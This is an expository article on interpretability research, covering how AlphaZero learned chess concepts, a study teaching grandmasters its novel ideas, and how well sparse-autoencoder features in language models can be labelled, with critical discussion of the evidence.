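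But the position determines all of these concepts, so a probe might succeed even if training had contributed nothing. McGrath and colleagues therefore ran the same probes on the raw board and on the untrained network, where they did badly for many concepts. During training, accuracy stayed low until about step 32,000 of a million and then rose quickly. In the trained network, it typically rose through the first ten of the 20 main layers and then levelled off.

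The researchers also tested which concepts could predict AlphaZero's own evaluation of a position. When they used only the numbers of each piece, the weight given to each piece approached the value beginners learn, such as nine pawns for a queen, after 128,000 training steps. When they used broader concepts, the total value of the pieces became important early, while king safety and mobility became important only from about 32,000 steps.

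Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, reached similar conclusions by studying games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training, before he had seen the other results. In his judgment, the version from 16,000 steps evaluated the worth of pieces only crudely, the version from 32,000 steps evaluated it soundly, and later versions improved mainly in king safety. The probes might have picked up information that the network never used, but Kramnik saw the same order of learning in the moves.

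In the first version of the paper, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) also reported "remarkable consistency" in how concepts developed when they trained AlphaZero a second time. The runs differed more in how they played openings. In one common opening, the Ruy Lopez, Black has two main replies that many players consider equally good. Two runs gave one of these replies a probability of about 90 per cent, and two others gave it less than 8 per cent. AlphaZero's choice between two good moves may therefore depend on chance.

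### What the probes missed

A probe can find only the concepts that researchers test for. When McGrath and colleagues broke AlphaZero's activations down into recurring patterns without using any human concepts, they could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers. They suggest that these layers either select moves or calculate something other than the concepts they had tested for.

Stockfish's measures of threats and material also became harder to read from some layers late in training, as AlphaZero got stronger. A mismatch like this can have a more ordinary cause than AlphaZero moving away from human ideas. When the researchers looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score made its largest errors, they found 12 where it was too favourable to White. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen as part of an ongoing exchange.

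They think the difference comes from how the two programs search. Stockfish searches further when pieces are being exchanged, so its score for a single position doesn't have to account for the next capture. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network has to look ahead a little. Looking ahead is a familiar idea, but the list of concepts barely covered it. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) cites later work by Jenner and colleagues, who found that Leela, another chess network, also learns to look ahead.

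### Searching for concepts that people lack

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues then searched for concepts without starting from a human list. They posted their method in 2023 as *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* and published the final version in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, and looked for concepts that explain why AlphaZero prefers one plan to another.

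The researchers started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero from late in its training preferred different moves. The versions differed by 75 points on the Elo scale, the standard measure of chess strength, so the stronger one should score about 61 per cent against the weaker one. Whatever AlphaZero had learned between the two versions was likely to be fairly advanced.

For each position, AlphaZero's search provides the line of play it chose and others it rejected. If AlphaZero chose a line because of some concept, the concept should be more strongly present along that line than along a rejected one. Let $z_t^+$ be the activations after $t$ moves of the chosen line, and $z_t^-$ the activations after $t$ moves of a rejected line. The program then looks for a concept vector $v$ that solves this problem:

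$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \quad\text{for all } t \le T$$

Here $v \cdot z$ is the strength of the concept, calculated like the strength of a feature, and $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $v$. Minimising this sum sets most entries to zero, so the concept involves only a few neurons. The problem is convex, so a program cannot get stuck on a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

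A list of zeros solves the formula as printed, because it satisfies every condition and has the smallest possible sum. Ruling it out takes a further requirement, such as a minimum gap between the two sides. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, with activations of (2, 1) and then (3, 1) along the chosen line, and (1, 1) and then (1, 2) along the rejected one. If the gap must be at least 1, the best solution is $v$ = (1, 0). It gives the second neuron no weight, and the resulting strengths are 2 and then 3 along the chosen line, and 1 at both steps along the rejected one.

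Some plans work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. For these, Schut and colleagues reverse the inequality, so that the concept is weaker along the chosen line. They also add conditions from rejected lines that branch off later, so fewer vectors fit by accident.

Many accidental solutions probably remain, because one of the two layers that Schut and colleagues searched has 16,384 neurons and a few lines of play supply far fewer conditions. They expected some of the vectors to represent well-known ideas and others to apply only to a single position, so they used two filters to find the useful ones.

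### Teaching a weaker network

The first filter tests whether another network can learn the concept. For each vector $v$, the researchers collected prototypes, which are other positions where $v$ satisfies the same inequalities. In one prototype, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack Black's king, and most players would capture on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves the queen back to c1 and regroups its pieces on the other side of the board, the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

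The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of the prototypes. Schut and colleagues trained it to imitate the final version on some of the prototypes and tested it on the others. It improved more than another copy of the student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it reached a level on the test positions that had taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

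The comparison with random positions rules out the possibility that any lesson from a stronger player would have helped as much. But the copy that learned from prototypes also improved more on random test positions, so some of the benefit may come from the prototypes being good teaching material in general, whatever concept they share.

### Comparing AlphaZero's games with human games

The second filter is meant to remove concepts that people already use. Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network. For each set of games, a standard calculation produced a list of directions, $u_1, u_2, \dots$, that together describe the activations. They then tried to rebuild the concept vector from the same number of directions, $k$, from each list. The novelty score is the difference between the two errors:

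$$\min_{\beta}\Big\|v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{\text{human}}\Big\|^2 \;-\; \min_{\gamma}\Big\|v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{\text{AZ}}\Big\|^2$$

β and γ are the amounts of each direction used. Suppose that $v$ is (3, 4) and we can use only one direction from each list. If the direction from human games is (1, 0), the closest we can get is (3, 0), with a squared error of 16. If the direction from AlphaZero's games is (0, 1), we can get to (0, 4), with a squared error of 9. The novelty score is 16 − 9 = 7, so AlphaZero's games express this concept better. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if the score was positive for every $k$ they tried. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2 per cent of the original candidates passed both filters.

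The score compares games, though, not what people know. A grandmaster may understand an idea but rarely get the chance to play it, and AlphaZero's games may lead to unusual positions. The overall difference was also modest. In the layer with 16,384 neurons, activations from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, about 5 per cent more than the 7,857 for human games.

### The grandmaster study

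Schut and colleagues then tested whether people could learn the remaining concepts. They recruited four grandmasters, all of whom hold or have held a world championship title. The study had three phases:

1. The players solved puzzles made from the prototypes, which gave a baseline.
2. They studied the same puzzles together with the lines of play that AlphaZero had calculated.
3. They solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

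Each player had a different set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. The researchers randomly divided the puzzles between the first and third phases. They did not name or describe the concepts to the players, or tell them which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
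|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

All four grandmasters improved. Together they solved 25 per cent of the puzzles before studying AlphaZero's lines and 47 per cent afterwards. Their scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

One example shows how hard these concepts are to put into words. In the first of two puzzles that Schut and colleagues describe, the player moved a bishop to e3, a natural move that develops a piece and helps to control the centre. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, tempting Black to drive it away by pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. In the line that AlphaZero calculated, White later gives up the queen, worth nine points, for a bishop and a knight worth six. The pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed,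 so White stands better after a sacrifice that would otherwise lose.

In the second puzzle, AlphaZero plays a quiet move, queen to d2. The same player also missed this move but could explain it after seeing AlphaZero's line. The move keeps a black knight out of e4, protects f4, and puts the queen on a better square in case White later pushes a pawn to b4. The player called this pawn push "not natural". The push gives up a pawn and opens lines near White's king, which players normally avoid.

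Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept involves using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term or preventive aims, often by placing the pieces better. That description would fit a lot of good chess, so it isn't enough to work out which positions the concept covers. They admit that their explanation may not capture the concept fully and that it is not obvious what the two puzzles have in common. They also compared the vector with named concepts and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. The player nevertheless went from solving none of the four puzzles for this concept to solving two of four new ones.

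### How much the players learned

The improvement is less certain than the paper's statistics suggest. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. But that standard error is too small for their counts. If eight scores rose, three stayed the same, two fell and the total gain was 11 puzzles, the standard error must be at least about 0.32, which puts the gain at most 2.7 standard errors above zero.

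A simpler check is to count only the ten concepts for which the score changed. If rises and falls were equally likely, eight or more of the ten would be rises about 5.5 per cent of the time. The result is encouraging but could still be partly luck, especially since the 13 concepts were spread across only four people. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that firm statistical conclusions would require a larger one.

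The study had no control group of players who solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's lines in between. Dividing the puzzles at random avoids a systematic difference in difficulty, but with four puzzles per concept, one easy puzzle changes the score by 25 percentage points. The researchers report no later test, so we do not know how long any improvement lasted.

Even if the improvement is real, the players may have learned something more general than the individual concepts. After seeing AlphaZero prefer a surprising move in a dozen puzzles, they may have started to look for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that players at this level already look for such moves routinely. They could have tested for this effect by having a second group study AlphaZero's lines for unrelated concepts before taking the same final test. They made a similar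 comparison for the student networks, but not for the grandmasters.

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes testing whether someone has understood a machine's chess concept by asking them to predict whether it applies to new positions. This is more direct than the grandmasters' test, which was to find AlphaZero's move, because they could have found the move for some other reason. When nobody can check the concept itself, the paper suggests measuring instead whether the person gets better at the task, for example by gaining Elo points. Matching AlphaZero's moves in a few chosen puzzles does not show that a player will win more games.

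Still, the study separates teaching by example from teaching by description, which the retina experiment could not do because everyone who practised on retinas had also heard what to look for. The grandmasters saw only positions and moves, so if they learned a concept, they learned it without a name. Schut and colleagues think a truly new concept may need a new word, but they avoided the problem by relying on the players' ability to recognise patterns in examples. As a result, the players have no short way to pass on what they learned. They would have to show someone else the positions and hope they noticed the same pattern.

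In these examples, AlphaZero's ideas can look strange even though their parts, such as provoking a weakness and sacrificing a piece, are familiar to chess players. Schut and colleagues speculate that people have fixed expectations about which ideas matter in which positions, while AlphaZero puts less emphasis on the value of the pieces and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. If they are right, people often know the individual concepts but not the new combination, or when to use it.

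### Newer chess networks

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied a transformer that plays chess at grandmaster level without search. They used probes to look for six concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away). Their best method detected well-defined concepts with about 80 to 85 per cent accuracy in the early layers, but typically only 50 to 65 per cent by layer 15 of 18.

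Lomasov and colleagues' results do not establish their conclusion that the deeper layers, which matter most for strong play, drift towards "alien" representations. The last layers have to produce a move, so they may discard information about the position once earlier layers have used it, just as a person who has decided on a move no longer needs to think about every outpost on the board. To show that the deeper layers use alien concepts, researchers would have to find those concepts and measure what they do.

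The same study tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting order of the back-row pieces, which makes memorised openings little use. With the best method, probes trained on ordinary chess were 4 to 11 percentage points less accurate on Chess960. Lomasov and colleagues take this as evidence that the network had memorised patterns rather than learned general concepts. The network's play also drops to near amateur level in Chess960, which is consistent with their view. However, they had only 40 Chess960 positions for each concept, and a probe can also fail because it was fitted too closely to its training positions.

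*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) starts from the network's own features instead of a list of human concepts. The researchers looked at the squares that activate each feature most, proposed a meaning, and checked it with rules that a program can apply to many positions. Three chess players also rated how consistent and how complex the features were. Chess suits rule-based checks because a program can determine facts such as whether a piece is under attack. There is no equivalent way to determine with certainty whether an "airplane" neuron is really responding to a shiny tube.

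*Chessformer* (2026) used a similar approach and found features for well-known ideas such as forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once, and pins, in which a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one. It also found less familiar patterns that capture meaningful differences between positions. The network's design lets researchers see which squares a feature responds to, so they can easily display even patterns that have no name.

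### Olah's conjecture

These chess networks are useful for examining a conjecture by interpretability researcher Chris Olah about how understandable networks are as they become more capable. Evan Hubinger described it in a 2019 post, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, based on his own interpretation of what Olah believed.

According to the conjecture, very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat larger ones are harder, because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and rely on confused approximations. As capacity increases further, the concepts become clearer until the models reach roughly human level. Beyond that, the concepts stay crisp but become "quite alien", so the models again become harder to understand. Olah's evidence for the middle of this curve was that he had found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than AlexNet, a less advanced one.

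The early part of the curve may not hold for every kind of network. *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?* includes an objection from Neel Nanda, who doubts that it holds for language models because one-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones. The post replies that large language models may still be in the confused stage. That would save the conjecture, but the conjecture is hard to refute when nobody can say in advance where a model lies on the curve. In chess, researchers can at least use Elo ratings to compare a program's strength with that of people.

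AlphaZero fits the rising part of the curve fairly well, because human concepts became much easier to read from its activations as it went from random moves to competent play. The evidence for a later decline is weaker. Stockfish's measures of threats and material became less readable as AlphaZero got stronger, but these are simplified formulas, and a grandmaster's understanding of a threat may differ from the formulas too. AlphaZero is known to be superhuman only when it combines the network with search, and McGrath and colleagues probed the network alone, so the network may not have been far beyond human level.

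The results from Lomasov and colleagues are only indirect evidence, because they concern depth within a network rather than playing strength. They would be more relevant if stronger play depended more on the deeper layers. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* reports such a result for a single fixed network at different skill levels. But greater reliance on deeper layers does not show that people would find the concepts there alien.

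The grandmasters missed most of AlphaZero's moves at first, yet appeared to learn some of the ideas behind them from a few examples. If so, the best human players can learn some concepts that are "alien" in the sense of being unfamiliar to them. Hubinger similarly suggests that the final drop in the curve appears only because the reader is an unaided human, and that people with help from AI might continue to understand more capable models. However, Schut and colleagues discarded nearly all their candidate concepts before any grandmaster saw a puzzle, and kept only those that a weaker network could learn quickly, so we can't infer from their results what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

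A direct test would compare chess networks ranging from beginner strength to well beyond the world champion, and measure how much of each network's play people could explain with concepts they had learned. McGrath and colleagues saved versions of AlphaZero during training that cover much of this range, but they probed them only for concepts people had already defined. When a probe is less accurate on a stronger version, the network's concepts may have become confused, or they may be crisp but unfamiliar, as Olah's conjecture predicts. Probes for human concepts cannot distinguish these two cases.

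## Features inside language models and how many can be given a label

McGrath and colleagues could look for a concept in AlphaZero only if they had thought of it first. Researchers who study language models often extract thousands of features without deciding what to look for, and then try to label each one. If many features turned out to be real but impossible to label, the model would seem to rely on concepts people have no words for, although labels can also fail for less interesting reasons.

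A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Each layer computes a list of activations for every token. The list has 3,584 entries in Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google used in much of this research.

Labelling neurons one at a time mostly fails. In 2023 OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write short explanations for about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an older model. Only 5,203 of the explanations, less than 2 per cent, accounted for more than half of the variation in a neuron's activations.

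### Superposition

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, is superposition. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons, so some neurons must help represent more than one feature.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons but represents three features: French text, spelling mistakes and chemistry. It can give each feature a direction 120° away from the other two:

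| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French text | 1 | 0 |
| Spelling mistakes | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Chemistry | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If a text contains spelling mistakes at strength 2 and neither of the other features, the neurons have activations of −1 and 1.73. Neuron 1 changes for all three features, so we can learn little from its value alone. But if we take the dot product of the activations with each direction, we get strengths of −1 for French, 2 for spelling mistakes and −1 for chemistry. Setting the negative values to zero leaves only spelling mistakes, at the correct strength.

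The method works less well when features occur together. If a text is in French and has spelling mistakes, both at strength 2, its activations are 1 and 1.73, and the same calculation gives each of these features a strength of only 1. If all three features are equally strong, they cancel, and the activations are the same as for a text with none of them. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few features are present at a time. Interference is much weaker in a real model, because two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a typical overlap of about 0.02, compared with 0.5 in this example.

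Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Neurons can be polysemantic without it. If a layer with two neurons represented only two features, and both feature directions were diagonal to the neuron axes, each neuron would respond to both features even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is right, the three directions are a better guide to the toy network than its two neurons, but researchers have to find such directions from the activations alone. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the activations $x$ as a sum of a few features. Its encoder computes a list of feature strengths $z$, and its decoder uses them to rebuild the activations:

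$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = \sum_j z_j d_j + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The directions $d_j$ form the dictionary, which usually has many more entries than the layer has neurons. One widely used dictionary for Gemma-2-9B has 16,384. Training adjusts the encoder weights $W_{\text{enc}}$, the directions and the constants $b$ to reduce this loss, averaged over many activations:

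$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty equal to the sum of the feature strengths, multiplied by a number λ that sets its weight. Developers usually fix the length of every direction at 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could shrink the strengths and lengthen the directions, which would lower the penalty without using fewer features.

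In the toy example, the activations (−1, 1.73) need only one feature from the correct dictionary, at strength 2, so the penalty is 2λ. A dictionary whose directions run along the neurons' axes can also rebuild the activations perfectly, but it needs two features, at strengths 1 and 1.73, for a penalty of 2.73λ. The penalty therefore favours the correct dictionary, but it also makes the strengths slightly too small. When only the spelling feature is active, the loss is $(2 - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is lowest at $z = 2 - \lambda/2$ instead of 2. A popular variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest strengths.

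### How a model labels the features

Nobody can read through the examples for every feature in a large dictionary, so researchers have language models write the labels. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a widely used procedure:

1. Run the model on 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature is active.
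2. Show a second language model 40 passages of 32 tokens in which the feature is active, with the active tokens marked, and ask what they have in common.
3. Give the resulting label and some new passages to a scoring model, which has to predict where the feature is active.

One feature was active on phrases such as "circle back" and on the words "retreat" and "regression". Its label described words for movement or change that often indicate a return or reversal.

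Three kinds of prediction are common. In detection, the scoring model predicts which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it is given passages with some tokens marked and predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. In simulation, it estimates how strongly each token activates the feature, and the score is the correlation between its estimates and the real activations. Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate labels for 81 features. The ratings correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

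A labelling model given only the passages that activate a feature most strongly tends to write a precise label that fails for weaker activations. Giving it passages from the whole range of activations can make the label too vague to be useful.

### About half of the features

Labels score very well on these tests. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) had a model label 200 random features from a sparse autoencoder, with an average detection accuracy of 90 per cent. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) had already reported that such features consistently scored higher than the alternatives it tested.

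In the detection test, half the passages activate the feature, whereas in ordinary text a typical feature is active in fewer than one passage in 10,000. Suppose predictions based on a label are correct for 90 per cent of active passages and 90 per cent of inactive ones. If one of 10,000 ordinary passages activates the feature, these predictions would probably identify it, but they would also wrongly flag about 1,000 others.

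A model can pass some tests of a label without using the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website about model features. The software that built the tests had marked an average of 3.6 tokens in inactive passages and 1.9 in active ones. A rule based only on the number of marks, given how many the inactive passages had, was right 97 per cent of the time. Language models given the labels were right 84 per cent of the time. Chen found no sign that these models had relied on the number of marks, so their scores may still reflect the labels, but a high score alone cannot establish that.

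Chen also tested labels on ordinary stretches of text without such clues. The correlation between predicted and real activations was 0.33 with the correct labels and 0.01 when Chen shuffled the labels among the features. The labels therefore contain information about the features, but predictions based on them account for only about 11 per cent of the variation in activations.

Human experts are also stricter than the detection scores suggest. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, asked three interpretability researchers to judge labels for all 16,384 features in one Gemma-2-9B dictionary. Each feature had labels from three different language models:

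| Verdict | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labels fit | 51% | 46% | 45% |
| The labels miss a pattern that the expert can see | 5% | 9% | 9% |
| The expert can see no pattern | 43% | 45% | 46% |
| Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Each expert had about two hours and gave final verdicts on about 100 features. A simple classifier then used these to predict verdicts for the rest of the dictionary. Kim and colleagues checked both sets against more careful verdicts by one of the researchers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the experts' own verdicts scored 0.60 to 0.65 and the classifier's 0.23 to 0.29. The comparison was unusually hard because the software had selected many ambiguous features for inspection. Even so, "about half" is a rough estimate for one layer of one model.

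### Why a label can fail

The most hopeful explanation for a poor score is that a better label exists. In Kim and colleagues' study, one expert rejected the label "missing" after finding few matching passages, but changed the verdict after noticing paraphrases such as "citation omitted". Labelling models can miss patterns too, especially if a feature depends on text further back than the 32 tokens they receive.

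Other features are easier to describe by their effects on the output than by the texts that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes Gemma-2-9B produce words about reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple description. To find more such features, they amplified each feature, had a language model describe how the output changed, and measured whether that description was easier to guess from the altered text than from the original. Many features whose activating texts had yielded poor labels could be labeled well this way.

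A feature's score also depends partly on chance. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same features repeatedly while changing details of the procedure. In one small model, the random choice of passages accounted for 59 per cent of the variance in simulation scores, and the type of autoencoder for less than 7 per cent. For three of the four kinds of score they tested, the ten highest-scoring features in one random sample overlapped with the ten highest in another about as much as chance would predict. A single low score is therefore weak evidence that a feature has no good label.

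A poor labelling score may also be due to the feature itself. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) compares sparse autoencoders, which learn to rebuild one set of activations, with transcoders, which learn to predict a component's output from its input. Transcoder features had higher labelling scores, and their labels remained more accurate for weak activations, so some of the poor scores for sparse autoencoders must come from how they divide up the activations. Features can also be active too rarely to label. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma-2-9B, 15 per cent were never active in Paulo and colleagues' 10 million tokens, though this fell to 1 per cent with text closer to the model's training data.

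The remaining possibility is that the feature represents a real concept without a name. Someone who had no word for "liquid" might look at a feature that is active for water, blood and oil and conclude that it responds to three unrelated things. Kim and colleagues' categories don't include such a feature, so an expert who sees no pattern has to call it "noisy activation", which counts as a failure of the autoencoder. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their categories may be incomplete.

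In principle, we can tell these explanations apart. If the label is poor, other labelling models, longer passages or a description of the feature's effects should raise the score. If the feature is an artifact of extraction, it should rarely reappear when researchers retrain the dictionary, and removing it should have little consistent effect on the model. If the feature is an unnamed concept, it should reappear and have a consistent effect even though every label scores poorly. The most direct test would be to show people passages that do and do not activate the feature, without a label, and see whether they can classify new ones. Schut and colleagues did something similar when they taught grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas through examples.

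The limited evidence suggests that many unlabelled features are accidents of a particular training run. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that features that tend to reappear in new training runs are about 4.5 times as likely as the rest to have a perfect detection score. The unstable features mostly respond to punctuation and word fragments. If there are many unnamed concepts, they should be among the stable features that still have poor labels.

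### What the dictionary leaves out or distorts

Labels can describe only what the dictionary captures. Researchers measure how much it captures with explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that always gives the average activations. One of Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders, which used about 160 features per token, reached 0.85. No feature accounts for the other 15 per cent of the variance, so nobody can label it. It might be noise or contain concepts the dictionary missed.

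Even the part of the activations that an autoencoder reconstructs may be built from the wrong features. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, and the best, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. The autoencoders found the common features and missed nearly all the rare ones, which is a problem for anyone looking for specialised concepts.

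The penalty that selects good directions in the toy example can also damage features when one concept contains another. Suppose the token "short" activates a general feature for words starting with S and a specific feature for the word itself, each at strength 1 and in perpendicular directions. The penalty is 2λ. An autoencoder that instead learns a single direction halfway between the two can rebuild the same activations at strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The general feature then stays inactive for "short", which researchers call absorption. Someone relying on the general feature's otherwise correct label would wrongly expect it to activate for "short".

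A larger dictionary may also split one feature into several. This is helpful if a feature for "bank" becomes one for investment banks and another for river banks, but the division can be arbitrary. Kim and colleagues' experts found a feature for words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another for "state". Both labels could be accurate, and the strange boundary was visible only when an expert compared the two features.

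### Different dictionaries for the same model

According to Barez and colleagues, retraining a sparse autoencoder from a different random start often reproduces fewer than half of its features, although broader groups of related features may be more consistent. Common features with clear meanings tend to be the most stable.

More careful training may not solve this problem, because several sets of concepts can fit the same activations equally well. Squires and Ravikumar (2026) give a small example in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*. Suppose a layer has only two possible states, u and v, and each occurs half the time. There could be two equally common concepts, one that always produces u and one that always produces v. Or there could be a common concept, present three-quarters of the time, that produces u in two cases out of three and v in the third, and a rarer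 concept, present the rest of the time, that always produces v. Both explanations predict the observed frequencies exactly. But when the layer is in state v, the concept is certain under the first explanation, while under the second either concept is equally likely. Researchers cannot choose between the explanations from the activations alone, so they need further assumptions, such as sparsity, which may be wrong.

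### Labels for random networks

Features can get good labels even in an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced all the weights of several language models with random numbers and trained sparse autoencoders on the randomized models. In many cases the labels scored about as well as those for the trained models, though the gap was wider for the smallest models. Scores fell to around chance only when the researchers gave each token a new random code each time it appeared.

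An autoencoder can probably find easily labelled features in a random network because text is already sparse. Most words are absent from most passages, and even a random network produces similar activations whenever the same word appears. A feature for "however" can therefore be easy to label but reflect the text rather than anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues also found a difference that the scores did not show. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which fits the idea that they are more abstract, whereas most features in the random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

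Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and made the autoencoder partly random. Each direction in the dictionary started at random and could turn by at most 37° during training:

| Measure | Normal autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Identifying a given concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
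| Editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results make the normal features look more arbitrary than they probably are. In the model's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction has an overlap of about 0.02 with any particular target, but turning it by 37° can raise that overlap to 0.6. The "partly random" features could therefore still learn a great deal. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the explained variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. Still, the experiment shows that the usual tests hardly distinguish a dictionary that can learn freely from one whose learning is restricted.

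### Curves and absent concepts

An autoencoder of this kind represents every concept as a single direction, but networks sometimes store information on curves. In the circles that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in language models, a number's position on the circle matters, and no single direction captures it. An autoencoder can only approximate a circle with several features that each cover a short arc. With ten evenly spaced features, one active at a time, the reconstruction misses up to about 10 per cent of the activation's squared length. Each feature might get an accurate label, such as "numbers ending in 3", but none of the labels would describe the circle, which may be what the model uses to add.

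A different problem arises when a neuron responds to the absence of something. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) studies this in image classifiers. A network can recognise an Irish setter partly because the picture lacks another breed's snout. To do this, a neuron needs a positive connection from something that setters have and a negative connection from the other breed's snout. The images that activate the neuron most will never contain that snout, so anyone who looks only at those images will not learn that the snout suppresses it.

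Hesse and colleagues suggest also looking for inputs that make the neuron's value as low as possible. Their experiments did not involve language models, but the usual labelling procedure also misses such inputs because researchers show the labelling model only passages that activate the feature. Sparse autoencoders set negative values to zero, so researchers would have to look at the values before that step.

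### Evidence from interventions

Supporters of sparse autoencoders can answer some of these objections by changing features and observing what the model does. Changing the Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, had the effect one would expect from its label. Paulo and colleagues found that the effects of amplifying trained features were easier to describe than those of random features, especially at high strengths. A dictionary that is incomplete or differs between runs may still contain many features that work as described.

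Barez and colleagues recommend removing the feature, activating it alone, and checking that these changes do not affect other concepts. If removing the feature does not remove the concept, the feature may still be real, because the model may also represent the concept elsewhere.

Some interventions change a model's output without testing any feature's label. In the editing test that Korznikov and colleagues used, a program learns which feature strengths to copy from "Tokyo" to "Paris" so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The program can use any combination of features that works, and nobody has to know what they mean. The partly random autoencoder's success on this test therefore does not count against labels that correctly predict the effect of a single feature, but it makes successful editing poor evidence that the dictionary contains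 the model's own concepts.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not a rejection of the method. Heap and colleagues similarly accept that some features in trained models clearly come from learned computation. They cite chess research in which sparse autoencoders found far more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts may not be rare in the way that words are, so a random network gets less help from its input.

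### The labeller's vocabulary

Even with a perfect dictionary, the procedure would favour familiar concepts. The labelling model learned its words from people, and Paulo and colleagues instructed it to give a concise description and not to focus on giving examples. It can combine existing words in new ways, so it may succeed with a concept that has no name but can be described briefly. If a pattern is easier to recognise than to describe, like the ones the grandmasters studied, the best label will be vague or wrong.

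Stricter scoring does not remove this bias. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two language models wrote one-sentence labels for features and tested each other's. Some of the passages where a feature was inactive came from places where a similar feature was active, which makes it harder for a vague label to succeed. This tests labels better, but both models use much the same human vocabulary. If neither can describe a feature, we cannot tell from that whether the feature is meaningless or merely unfamiliar.

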